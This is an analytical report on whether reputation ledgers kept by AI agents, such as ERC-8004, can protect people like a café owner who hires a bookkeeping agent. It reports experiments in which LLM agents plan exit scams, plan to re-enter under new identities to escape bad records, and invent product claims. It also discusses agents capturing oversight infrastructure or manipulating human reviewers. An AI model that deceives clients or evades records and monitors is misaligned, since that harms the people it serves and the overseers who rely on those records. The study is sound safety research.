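# Can reputation systems among AI agents give humans guarantees when the agents keep the ledger?

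## What an agent-kept reputation ledger is, and what would count as a guarantee

A reputation system records how participants in a market behave and turns the record into a score that others can act on. Online marketplaces have long run such systems, with human buyers writing the ratings and a company keeping the database. AI agents, meaning AI systems that buy, sell, delegate or rate with little human supervision, are now getting their own reputation systems. In these, agents may write the ratings, and may also compute the scores or maintain the ledger, the shared record of identities, ratings and events. Some AI safety proposals rely on these records to keep agents honest. But a record that helps agents trade with one another may still do little for people outside the network, who neither write it nor read it.

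Suppose a café owner tells her agent to get the year's books done. Her agent has never hired a bookkeeper, so it searches a public registry and finds a bookkeeping agent that nobody she knows has used. It sees 140 ratings averaging 96 out of 100, nearly all from other agents, and hires it. The bookkeeping agent can now read her bank statements and invoices, pay her suppliers and draft her tax return. It may do good work, but it may also misfile her expenses, pad its bill or sell her customer list. She will not look at the ratings, and she would not recognise any of the raters if she did.

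Her protection is supposed to come from a feedback loop. After the bookkeeping agent does the job, her agent posts a rating, and a formula combines it with earlier ratings into a score. Other agents that need bookkeeping done use the score to decide whom to hire. Their decisions raise or lower the earnings of the bookkeeping agent's operator, the person or firm that deployed it, and the prospect of earning less is the only deterrent to bad work.

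A weakness at any step weakens the whole loop. A report covers only what the rater noticed, so if the tax office finds an error in the café owner's books two years later, her agent will already have given the bookkeeping agent a score of 100. If the bookkeeping agent sells the customer list, the harm falls on the customers, who don't submit ratings. A low score has no effect if no one checks it, or if the operator can return the next week under a new name. The café owner is affected by the agent's conduct but takes no part in the loop herself.

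### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, puts much of this loop into public software. A blockchain is a database that many computers copy and extend under rules that make old entries very hard to change. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft in *ERC-8004* in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another "without pre-existing trust". The system went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records across the three blockchains by mid-May. The standard defines three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain.

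The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a token. The token points to a file, usually stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. Anyone can register an agent for the price of a transaction, and the owner can transfer the token. Open admission has produced many empty entries. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file with at least one declared service for only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. A complete file also proves little. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges in a later draft that cryptography can tie the file to the token but cannot ensure that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

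The Reputation Registry holds the feedback. Each entry contains the rated agent's number, the rater's wallet address, a numerical value and two free-text tags that name what the value measures, such as "uptime". The rater can also link to a longer file, with optional proof that a payment took place. Any wallet can post feedback, with no deposit, no registration and no earlier dealings with the agent. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get around this by opening a second wallet. If a rater withdraws an entry, the registry flags it but doesn't delete it. Anyone can append a reply to an entry.

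The rule about who may leave feedback has changed since the first draft. De Rossi and colleagues originally required an agent that accepted a job to authorise its client to leave feedback, so the café owner's agent would have needed the bookkeeping agent's permission. Contributors to the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004* argued that the requirement should be dropped because it discouraged feedback and did not stop Sybil attacks, in which one party gains influence by operating many identities that appear independent. The live registry does not require this authorisation.

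The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might re-run the job with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a given model produced the output. Of the registries, this one would come closest to an outside audit, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks. Another problem is that, in Ethereum's later draft, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and chooses the validator.

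None of the registries contains an official score. The reputation program will return an average, but whoever asks for it must first supply a list of raters to count and can also filter by tag. If F is the set of feedback entries about agent *a* that come from the chosen raters C, carry the chosen tags T and have not been withdrawn, the score is

S(a) = (sum of the values in F) / (number of entries in F).

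So the 96 that the café owner's agent judged favorably depends on somebody's choice of C and T. The tags don't determine what the number means either. Xiong and colleagues looked at 19 Ethereum entries tagged "review" and found a median of 4, with the middle half of the values running from 4 to 86. Some raters were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. The drafters left these problems to outside scoring services, which they expected to develop around the registries.

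"Agents rate agents" also still describes the plan more than current practice. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on the Ethereum research forum, found that ordinary wallets give most of the feedback in ERC-8004 and that agents rarely interact with one another there. The use of ordinary wallets is limited evidence of human involvement, since a program can hold the key to one as easily as a person can. Many of the raters may also not be separate parties. Xiong and colleagues flagged more than half of the reviewers on each of the three blockchains as coordinated Sybil identities.

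### Four powers over a ledger

"The agents maintain the ledger" can describe very different arrangements. Keeping a ledger involves admitting identities, writing reports, computing scores, and deciding which entries stand and in what order. Agents can hold any one of these powers without the others.

Admission rules decide who can take part. ERC-8004 lets in anyone who pays the fee. If existing agents had to approve newcomers, they could shut out an honest competitor or admit copies of themselves, and the café owner's agent would see only the bookkeepers they had approved.

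The first power agents get is writing reports, because the agent that hired the bookkeeper is the one directly involved. An agent with only this power can lie about its own dealings, but it cannot change what others have written, and whoever computes the score can still ignore its reports.

Whoever computes the scores can change how agents rank without altering an entry, so this power is easy to underrate. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a design for a market in software work, gives a good example. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, as measured by automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks at 88%, plus 30 security audits at 85% under expert review. A client needs a security audit. From the same records, a score that pools all tasks favours the first agent, while a score that counts only audits and gives expert review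 more weight than an automated scan favours the second. In this design the score also governs which data and tools an agent may use, so whoever sets the formula controls access as well as hiring.

The infrastructure company Quicknode, for example, runs an explorer for ERC-8004. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the explorer's feedback score includes only entries with a value between 0 and 100 and a tag on the company's list. The formula also penalises feedback from wallets with little history, and it lowers an agent's reliability rating if raters often withdraw their feedback about it. These rules are sensible, but they are Quicknode's choices. As described, the last rule seems to let a hostile rater hurt an agent by praising it and then withdrawing the praise, unless the penalty for wallets with little history prevents this. Quicknode correctly points out that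 neither it nor anyone else downstream can forge an entry or delete one from the blockchain. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a complaint with a tag that isn't on the company's list stays on the public record permanently but doesn't affect the feedback score.

A guarantee also depends on who controls the record. A digital signature shows who wrote an entry, but as Chishti and colleagues note, it does not stop the log's operator from deleting the entry or refusing to accept it. They therefore store cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence on a blockchain that no participant can control alone, though a large enough group of record-keepers acting together could. Timing matters too, because a complaint about the bookkeeping agent that arrives after the next ten clients have hired it is nearly as useless as one that was erased.

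A ledger is agent-kept if agents decide what goes into it, how to score it or which version counts. It matters to the café owner which of these the agents control. If they only write the reports, an accountant who examines some of the books can expose a false report, and a scorer outside the network can act on that finding. But if agents also compute the scores and control the entries, the accountant's finding may never reach the next client.

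### Three strengths of promise

Suppose the registry's promoters tell the café owner that highly rated bookkeeping agents are safe. They might mean any of three things.

They might mean a statistical tendency. For example, agents with scores above 95 might have mishandled a client's money in one job out of 2,000. An insurer could use that figure to set a premium, but it describes past agents under past incentives. Once a score of 95 brings in a lot of business, it attracts operators who want the score but have no interest in the conduct that used to go with it.

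They might instead have a theorem about incentives, to the effect that honesty pays for each agent as long as the others are honest. This is a claim about an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. In symbols, with uᵢ for the payoff to agent *i*, s* for everyone's equilibrium strategies and s*₋ᵢ for those of everyone except *i*:

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy sᵢ.

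The inequality can be correct and still leave her exposed. It covers one agent departing at a time, not twenty departing together. The same rules may also have a second equilibrium in which everybody gives everybody 100. And every *u* in the formula is an agent's payoff, so her loss counts only if something in the system reduces an agent's payoff because of it.

Or they might mean a bound that survives coordination. Write H(s) for the harm to humans when the agents jointly play s, and let A be the set of everything the agents could do within the stated assumptions, conspiracies included. The promise is then

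H(s) ≤ B for every s in A.

A payment limit at the café owner's bank has this form. If the bank lets the bookkeeping agent transfer no more than $500, the agent can steal at most $500 by transfer, regardless of its ratings or how many other agents help it. The assumption is that the bank enforces the limit, and she can check that without asking any agent. For a reputation system, the assumption might be that at least nine raters in ten are independent of the bookkeeping agent. She can rely on a bound based on that assumption only as far as she can check that it holds.

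In this report, "guarantee" means only a bound of this kind. Xiong and colleagues list four conditions that a score must meet to be trustworthy when some participants are hostile: the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale, a minority of raters cannot move the score at will, each rating reflects a real and verifiable interaction, and manipulation costs more than it brings in. They conclude that the live ERC-8004 registry meets none of them. Even a registry that met all four would not provide a guarantee, because a real transaction can end in a false rating, and a manipulator with some aim other than profit may accept the loss.

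### The case for reputation among agents

Scale is a serious reason to propose these systems. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect agents to trade in volumes and at speeds that no human could supervise deal by deal. The café owner hired an agent so that she would not have to vet bookkeepers. A good reputation system would give agents a reason to be honest in every transaction, even with nobody watching, because the long-run benefits of good standing would outweigh whatever they could gain by deceit. Agents that do useful work could charge more and would attract more business. The argument holds only if "the appropriate institutional underpinnings are in place", and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

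In the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that reputation could take the form of signed digital credentials. A marketplace issues the bookkeeping agent a credential for a completed job, the agent stores it, and the next client verifies the signature. The client should trust the credential only if it trusts the issuer, so the café owner now has to decide whether to trust the marketplace rather than the bookkeeping agent. Tomašev and colleagues also propose proof of personhood, a check that a unique human stands behind an account, to counter Sybil attacks on schemes that hand out money or other resources. Oversight would have three tiers, with automated monitors flagging suspicious activity, automated adjudicators able to freeze accounts, and human experts handling the hardest and most consequential cases. All of this would depend on tamper-proof ledgers.

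*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by an overlapping group, addresses a different risk. Human-level general intelligence might first emerge from a network of narrower agents that pool their skills, and testing each agent separately would then miss the danger. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation. Reputation is one of ten mechanisms in the market-design layer alone.

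They also ask much more of it than ERC-8004 delivers. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identity in a "central, tamper-proof market directory", tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Reputation scores would have to be Sybil-resistant and manipulation-proof. An agent that broke trust could quickly lose its credentials and have its assets frozen. Before a high-consequence job, an agent would also post a bond, which would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Under these rules the café owner would have a legal name to pursue and perhaps a deposit to claim, which is much more useful than a score of 96. But someone still has to make the scores manipulation-proof, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

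The layered design explicitly assumes that its layers add up to robust protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers independently misses one attack in ten, all four together miss one in 10,000. But identity checks, reputation scores, collusion detection and forensic work after an incident all draw on records of what the agents did. If agents can corrupt a record that all four layers depend on, the layers can fail together, and in the worst case the combined miss rate is one in ten.

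Tomašev and colleagues describe a version of this danger, which they call capture, in which powerful people or the agent collective itself might take over the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. They want several independent human bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene, though they warn that a capable system could manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with volume. Their proposal relies on legal identities and human investigators from outside the network, so it does not support the idea that agents could run the ledger by themselves.

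## When the threat of a bad record deters misconduct

The bookkeeping agent can pad the café owner's bill today or protect the rating that brings in tomorrow's clients. The rating deters it only if future business is worth more than the padding. Economists have a simple condition for when this is true, and most weaknesses of reputation systems amount to a change in one of its terms. The payoffs actually go to the agent's operator, who collects the fees, but this section calls them the agent's for simplicity.

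### The deterrence condition

Let r be the profit on one honest job, over and above what the operator could earn by putting the agent to some other use. Later jobs count for less than the current one, partly because money now is better than money later and partly because the next job may never come. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, covers both. A dollar of profit on the next job is worth δ dollars today, a dollar on the job after that is worth δ² dollars, and so on. The agent's future earnings are then worth

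V = rδ + rδ² + rδ³ + … = rδ/(1 − δ).

Now suppose misconduct on the current job would bring in an extra gain G. With probability q, the misconduct ends up on the ledger and clients act on it, so the agent loses all its later business and forfeits any deposit D it has posted. An agent that behaves keeps V + D. One that cheats pockets G and keeps V + D only with probability 1 − q. Cheating doesn't pay if

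V + D ≥ G + (1 − q)(V + D),

which simplifies to

q(V + D) ≥ G.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent makes a $2 profit on each job and δ is 0.99. Then V is $198, the value of 99 more jobs. With no deposit, the threat of a bad record deters misconduct worth up to about $178 if q = 0.9, but only up to about $20 if q = 0.1. These thresholds are the same whether the agent plans to cheat once or on every job until it is caught. But at q = 0.1, an agent that cheats on every job will get away with it nine times on average before it is caught.

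A bad record hurts the agent only if somebody notices the misconduct and reports it, the ledger keeps the report, the scoring formula counts it, and later clients look at the score. If each of these five steps works nine times in ten, q, the chance that all of them work, is only 0.59. Agents that keep the ledger control several of the steps, so in practice they set q, and they can push it close to zero by rejecting complaints or giving them no weight. The agent's total stake, V + D, has to be at least G/q to deter misconduct that gains it G. Deterring a gain of $178 takes a stake of $198 at q = 0.9 and $17,800 at q = 0.01. As q approaches zero, the required stake grows without limit, so no fixed stake is enough, however well the market pays honest agents.

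V is fragile too. Competition among cheap, plentiful agents lowers r along with clients' bills. If rivals bid the profit on a job down to two cents, V falls to $1.98 and a good name is hardly worth keeping. V also shrinks if the operator can start again under a new name.

Honest agents sometimes get bad reports too. Suppose an honest job leads to a ruinous mark with probability f. Cheating then raises the risk of ruin only from f to q, and the condition becomes (q − f)(V + D) ≥ G. V also falls, because honest careers are shorter. With f = 0.05, V drops from $198 to about $33, and at q = 0.9 the largest gain for which the record deters cheating drops from $178 to about $28.

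A market can forgive the odd complaint to avoid this, but dishonest sellers can exploit that tolerance. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for online merchants that ignores complaints up to a level slightly above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake. In their simulations, the penalty spared honest sellers completely. However, a calculating seller can cheat just enough to stay under the level. By their calculation, the harm rate from such a seller would be about 2%, rising to 12.5% if mistaken complaints quadrupled. The protection fails once complaints about cheats become hard to tell from mistaken ones. The result is still closer to a guarantee than most results on reputation, because it bounds the harm from a seller that exploits the rule as well as it can. But it assumes that buyers complain in good faith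 and that the platform counts the complaints, and an agent-kept ledger may satisfy neither assumption.

Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. In their model, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no standing as about one with a perfect rating. They chose that number rather than measuring it, but it is plausible that buyers complain less about trusted sellers, which would make q lowest for the agents that clients trust with the most. They propose penalising top-rated sellers more heavily for each excess complaint.

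### Why agents build reputations, and why reputations fade

The condition assumes that clients will drop an agent after a bad report. Game theorists explain this by supposing that clients are unsure what kind of agent they are dealing with.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed a chain store that faces a known number of would-be competitors, one after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market, so on a simple analysis it never fights. But if the competitors think there is a small chance that the store is the kind that always fights, an ordinary store will fight the early ones to pass for that kind, and will stop only near the end. A dishonest agent with a long future has the same reason to pass for an honest one, and while it does, its record looks exactly like that of an agent that would never cheat.

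Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a patient player can build such a reputation with little loss of earnings. Suppose clients think there is a 1% chance that the bookkeeping agent is incorrigibly honest. Call a job doubtful if clients put the chance of honest work on it below 80%. Each time the agent does a doubtful job honestly, Bayes' rule multiplies that 1% chance by more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. The chance cannot exceed 100%, so there can be at most 20 doubtful jobs, provided clients keep hiring and can see what the agent does. A patient agent can put up with 20 badly paid jobs, so it can count on earning nearly as much as if it had been able to bind itself to honesty from the start. The theorem guarantees the agent a minimum level of earnings but does not limit what clients or anyone else may lose.

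How clearly clients see the agent's conduct also matters. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that if others see a player's conduct only through noise, the player cannot keep up a reputation for noncredible behaviour forever. Noncredible behaviour is behaviour that would not be part of an equilibrium if everybody knew what kind of player they faced.

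Suppose clients see an error in 5% of an honest bookkeeper's jobs and 50% of a cheat's. If they are 99.9% sure that an agent is honest, one visible error lowers their confidence only to 99.0%. An agent this trusted loses almost nothing by cheating once, so it is tempted to cheat now and then. The errors add up, and clients eventually learn that it cheats. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extended the result to cases where the player cannot observe its own standing.

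Under the theorem, honest work can still be an equilibrium if q(V + D) is at least G and clients reliably punish cheats, even when everybody knows that the agent cares only about money. A good reputation fades when it rests on clients' guesses about the agent's character. So the café owner should put little weight on years of excellent ratings if she has no reason to think that honesty is still profitable.

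### Last jobs and large prizes

Suppose everyone knows that the bookkeeping agent's operator will shut it down at the end of June. No jobs follow the last one in June, so V is zero and the agent cheats. Clients expect this however the agent has behaved before, so good conduct on the second-to-last job gains it nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, use this reasoning to show that private reputations should make no difference in a market known to last 16 rounds. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, similarly study a game in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to help one another. They prove that if the last round is known, rational agents never help, even when everyone can see all past actions.

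Usually only the operator knows when the end is coming, which is worse for clients. If the operator decides to wind down, its δ might fall to 0.5, which would reduce V to $2. The café owner still sees 140 ratings averaging 96 in the registry. The likely result is an exit scam, in which a trusted trader takes people's money and disappears. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site, a result cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Some sellers may have left because of the complaints, so the figure may overstate deliberate cheating.

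Whoever runs the market can do the same thing on a larger scale. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, a large darknet market, closed the site and vanished with the bitcoin it held in escrow. Press reports put the loss at about $12 million. Sellers' ratings gave buyers no protection, because the administrators who stole the money controlled both the ratings and the escrow.

AI agents also notice when they can escape the consequences of a bad record. Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o agents sell goods to one another for ten rounds and asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller said it planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63% said they planned to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. These are only stated intentions, and asking a model about a loophole may suggest it to the model.

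The other classic failure is a single very large prize. If the bookkeeping agent can empty an account with $20,000 in it, the threat of losing future earnings worth $198 will not stop it, even when q is 1. A good record makes this worse, because clients hand more to agents they trust and so raise G. An agent can do 140 small jobs impeccably, at a profit, to get access to one large account and rob it. In Lei and colleagues' market, 23% of sellers similarly planned to build up ratings on cheap goods in order to cheat on expensive ones.

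### Rare and severe harm

Nothing in the condition measures what the victim loses. G is the agent's gain, and a tiny gain can go with an enormous loss. (Whether other agents would even count harm to humans as misconduct is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

Suppose the bookkeeping agent can save $5 a job by skipping a backup, and that once in 10,000 jobs this destroys a client's records. If the skipped backup can show up in the ledger only when records are destroyed, q is at most 0.0001, and deterring a saving of $5 takes a stake of at least $50,000. After 100 jobs each, about 99 in 100 of the agents that skip the backup still have clean records, so clients can't use the ledger to tell them from the careful ones.

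The agents' own ratings mostly reflect how jobs turned out, and when harms are rare, nearly all jobs turn out well. Humans therefore have to check whether agents took the precaution. Suppose an inspector outside the network examines one job in 20 and always notices a missing backup. If clients act on the findings, q rises to 0.05 and the necessary stake falls to $100, which the agent's $198 of future earnings already covers. The findings also have to reach clients by a route that the agents can't block.

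The alternative is to limit G directly, as the $500 transfer limit at the café owner's bank would. If q is 0.9, a stake of $556 is then enough. Without such a limit, nobody can say how large the stake must be, and when the harm is irreversible, the threat has to deter the first offense.

### What a deposit can do

A deposit puts money at risk in place of future earnings. It works as well on the last job as on the first, and it works for a newcomer with no reputation to lose. Rearranging the condition gives the size it must have:

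D ≥ G/q − V.

A deposit can make up for a small V, but it doesn't replace detection. With G capped at $500 and V at $198, the bookkeeping agent has to post a deposit of at least $358 if q is 0.9, and at least $4,802 if q is 0.1.

The deposit also ties up capital. If the tax office takes two years to find an error in the café owner's books, the deposit has to stay locked for two years. At an interest rate of 8%, locking up $358 for two years costs the operator about $57, on a job that earns $2. The operator will raise its prices or stay away, and operators with little capital will leave first. One deposit could cover many clients, but then the agent could cheat all of them at once and forfeit only one deposit, so the deposit has to grow with the number of jobs still open to dispute. The same calculation would apply to the bond that Tomašev and colleagues want agents to post before high-consequence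 jobs, where the gains from cheating are larger and harder to estimate.

Lei and colleagues tested deposits in their simulated market. A high-quality item cost the seller $4 to make and a low-quality one cost $2, but anything advertised as high quality sold for $8, so passing off a low-quality item as high-quality earned an extra $2. In some markets a seller could back its claim with an $8 deposit, which went to the buyer, less a $1 fee, if the buyer challenged the claim and it was false. If p is the probability of a challenge, the condition with V = 0 is 8p ≥ 2, so cheating stops paying once buyers challenge at least a quarter of false claims, regardless of how many rounds are left.

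That figure compares single sales, but a seller's budget of $18 a round paid for nine bad items or four good ones. A seller that could post deposits on all nine fakes would therefore lose by cheating only if buyers challenged a little over half of them. Deposits also burden honest sellers, who spend $16 making four good items and have to lock up another $32 to back them. Lei and colleagues note that if the deposits come out of the same budget, the profit from honest high-quality trade shrinks towards what sellers make in a market with only low-quality goods.

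Over five runs, the option of a deposit cut fake sales from an average of 46 out of 357 to 14 out of 462. Buyers had so much money that every item sold, so a bad rating cost the seller nothing, and the experiment was not a fair comparison of deposits and ratings. Cheating was always the most profitable choice in the markets without deposits, yet the agents cheated in only about 13% of sales, so they were not simply maximising profit.

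Deposits did not work under every condition. When Lei and colleagues told the sellers that a price war was under way, fake sales were about as common with the deposit option (8.0 on average) as without it (9.8). Because the deposit was voluntary, a cheat could also skip it and look for a buyer who didn't insist on one. Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and other agents could abuse that power if they held it.

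### Whether language-model agents respond to a record

So far we have assumed that the agent is a calculating profit-seeker. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that agents built on language models fit that description. A bad rating does not change the model's weights, so in their view the agent does not experience the damage as a deterrent. They conclude that reputation is the wrong tool for such agents and that rules should constrain the agents' conduct in advance. One reply is that the operator loses money when the rating drops and so has good reason to fix or replace the agent. But that takes time, and an agent can do many jobs before its operator notices a problem, so it matters whether agents adjust by themselves.

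In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that their reputation system, RepuNet, greatly increased cooperation among 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents rated one another, gossiped, and chose whom to deal with again. They played three games in which selfishness benefits the individual but hurts the group: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. In the last five rounds, they cooperated 93%, 85% and 98% of the time with RepuNet, compared with 9%, 19% and 17% without it.

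Ren and colleagues had given some of the agents prosocial personalities, so those agents were already inclined to cooperate. More important for a shared ledger, they also tested the system without gossip, so each agent could rate others only from its own dealings. Cooperation fell only slightly, to 90%, 81% and 96%. Most of the benefit came from agents remembering who had treated them badly, which doesn't require a ledger. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of the gossip was positive. If agents would rather praise than complain, q will be lower than the volume of feedback suggests.

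Zhu and colleagues made sure that no two agents met twice, so agents couldn't rely on their own memory of a partner. In each round one agent could give up c so that another gained b, and only the recipient saw whether it did. The recipient then sent everyone a message about it. An agent that refuses to help saves c now but can expect others to refuse it in the next round, a loss worth δb today, so cooperation can last if δ is at least c/b. Four reasoning models behaved much as the deterrence condition predicts. They never helped when there were no messages, but helped in 69% to 100% of cases when there were. They generally helped more as δ rose, and they mostly refused when they knew which round would be the last.

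Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, got much weaker results with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put pairs and groups of agents through four social dilemmas and scored the outcomes from 0% (everybody defects) to 100% (everybody cooperates). The models scored 7% with no mechanism to encourage cooperation, and 32% when partners changed every round but agents could see a new partner's recent conduct. The score fell to 23% when agents could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, although in theory this should help them judge whether a past defection was deserved. Playing repeatedly with the same partner gave 59%, and contracts with enforceable payments gave 80%.

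The detailed results are less favorable to reputation than the averages. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so an agent could do better with no record than with a good one. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, contrary to both the theory and what Zhu and colleagues found. The two studies used different games, models and prompts, and nobody has yet determined which difference explains the conflicting results.

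A bad record deters misconduct only if clients avoid sellers that have one, and Erlei and Meub's markets suggest that they may not. Sellers running on GPT-5.1 diagnosed a problem that the client couldn't assess, and they could do too little work or charge for work they hadn't done, much as the bookkeeping agent could. In some markets each seller kept a fixed label for all 16 rounds, so clients could remember which ones had cheated them. Sellers instructed to maximise their own profit planned to do too little work on nearly every serious problem, whether or not they had labels. Clients in these markets ended up with a total of $55 when sellers had labels and $160 when they didn't, compared with the $102 they would have had if they had stayed out of the market. They kept hiring sellers that had cheated them, as long as the price was low.

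When the sellers had no instructed goal, labels raised the clients' total from $103 to $184. Each client saw only its own history and everyone knew when the market would end, so this is a weak test of a public ledger. Still, q is zero if clients have the evidence but don't act on it.

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing the threat on its own. They had merchants running on four models write listings for real products in a crowded market. Even when told to be honest, the merchants made up 63% to 80% of the claims they added. The platform then lowered a merchant's star rating when complaints came in, and lower ratings meant fewer sales. This penalty alone changed almost nothing. A short note worked better. It was sent only after a merchant's rating had fallen, and it told the merchant to reconsider whatever might have reduced its sales. With the note kept in memory, the made-up share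 fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. When the penalty was explained to the merchants in every round, they talked about their reputations but still made up about half of their claims.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest. The evidence is incomplete, because no merchant received the same note without a penalty, and the note's wording may explain some of the effect. In any case, a falling score did not improve these agents' behavior until someone added a reminder to pay attention to it. On an open registry, the operator would be the one to add that reminder, and would have a reason to do so only if honesty were already more profitable.

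All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than ordinary chat models, some of which kept helping others even when it didn't benefit them. If that pattern continues, the deterrence condition will describe newer agents better than the ones tested, and they will more reliably be honest when q(V + D) exceeds G and dishonest when the ledger's keepers have let q fall too low.

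## Whether agents would punish harm done to humans

The bookkeeping agent can earn an accurate score of 96 and still sell the café owner's customer list. Its raters judge whether the books balanced and whether the bill matched the quote, and the customers whose names it sold don't rate it. So q, the chance that misconduct makes the agent lose later business, can be zero for this kind of harm even if every rater is honest.

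A reputation system gives agents a reason to treat people well if those people's complaints count. The café owner is a client through her own agent, which may notice a padded bill and complain. Her customers are outsiders who could post a complaint on ERC-8004, but it would cost the bookkeeping agent money only if other agents stopped hiring it, and they would have to give up a good bookkeeper for the sake of strangers.

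Work on agent governance often leaves this problem aside. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes open environments where agents from many organisations interact without a central authority. It focuses on how agents treat one another more than on how they treat humans.

### Why a bystander would punish

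*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proves that members of a community can keep one another honest even if they rarely deal with the same partner twice. This can work even when members know only what has happened to them personally, because anyone who gets cheated starts cheating others, and the fear of setting off this spread of distrust keeps everyone honest. When each member carries a label, such as a score on a shared ledger, that a fixed rule updates after every deal, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members.

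Neither result guarantees that agents would punish harm to the café's customers. Contagion starts when a victim cheats its next partner, but a customer whose address was sold has no next partner among the agents. A label could record harm to outsiders, but only if the updating rule counts it, and the theorem doesn't determine which rule a community will adopt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write in *Sustaining Cooperation* that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately. An open registry is not a small group, so it depends heavily on what the ledger records.

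Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, worked out why a bystander would bother to punish. In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, both get nothing. The community's rule is to deal honestly, except with a partner who broke the rule in its last deal. That partner gets cheated, and must deal honestly while it happens to clear its name. Following the rule is an equilibrium if

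δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)],

where δ is again the discount factor. The first term keeps an offender from resisting its punishment, and the second keeps an honest trader from cheating in the first place. The punisher needs no persuading, because cheating an offender pays α instead of 1. In markets where punishing means turning business away, the motive is different: a trader who won't join the boycott becomes a target of the next one.

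With α = 2, β = 1 and δ = 0.9, an offender gets −1 instead of 1 in its next deal. That loss is worth 1.8 today, so an agent won't cheat to gain 1. If agents can also gain g by harming a human during a deal, and the rule doesn't count this as an offence, they will do it whenever they gain from it, and trade among them will carry on as before. If the rule does count it as an offence, and the next partner can see that it happened, the same penalty deters harm for values of g up to 0.8, even when the agent is also considering cheating its partner in that deal.

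Either rule is self-enforcing once it is in place. Under the rule that ignores humans, an agent that punishes another for harming a human has cheated a trader in good standing, so the community will punish it. A well-meaning agent therefore can't fix the problem alone. Under the rule that protects humans, however, the agents would each gain g if they all agreed to stop counting harm to humans as an offence. The equilibrium doesn't rule out such a joint change, and agents that control the scoring formula can make it.

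Another difficulty with the model is that somebody has to tell traders how a prospective partner has behaved before. Milgrom and colleagues took their solution from the law merchant, the commercial custom that private judges are supposed to have applied at medieval fairs. A trader pays the judge to look up a prospective partner. Only traders who have done this can bring a dispute to the judge later, so the fee is also a kind of insurance. Cheated traders sue because they can win damages, and the losers pay because the judge tells later enquirers about unpaid awards. Others avoid a trader with an unpaid award because that trader has no reputation left to protect. The system works if these steps cost little relative to the profits of trade. However, the judge could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation unless he gets a bribe, and Milgrom and colleagues show only that the system can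 survive some threats of this kind.

The café's customers could not use such a court, because only traders can sue. A designer could change that by letting any injured human file a claim and shutting any agent with an unpaid award out of trade. Other agents would then have the same reason to avoid that agent, whoever had won the award. By protecting themselves, they would punish harm to humans even if they didn't care about humans. The design needs a judge who hears human claims fairly and whom the agents can't replace.

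### Law that agents need for themselves

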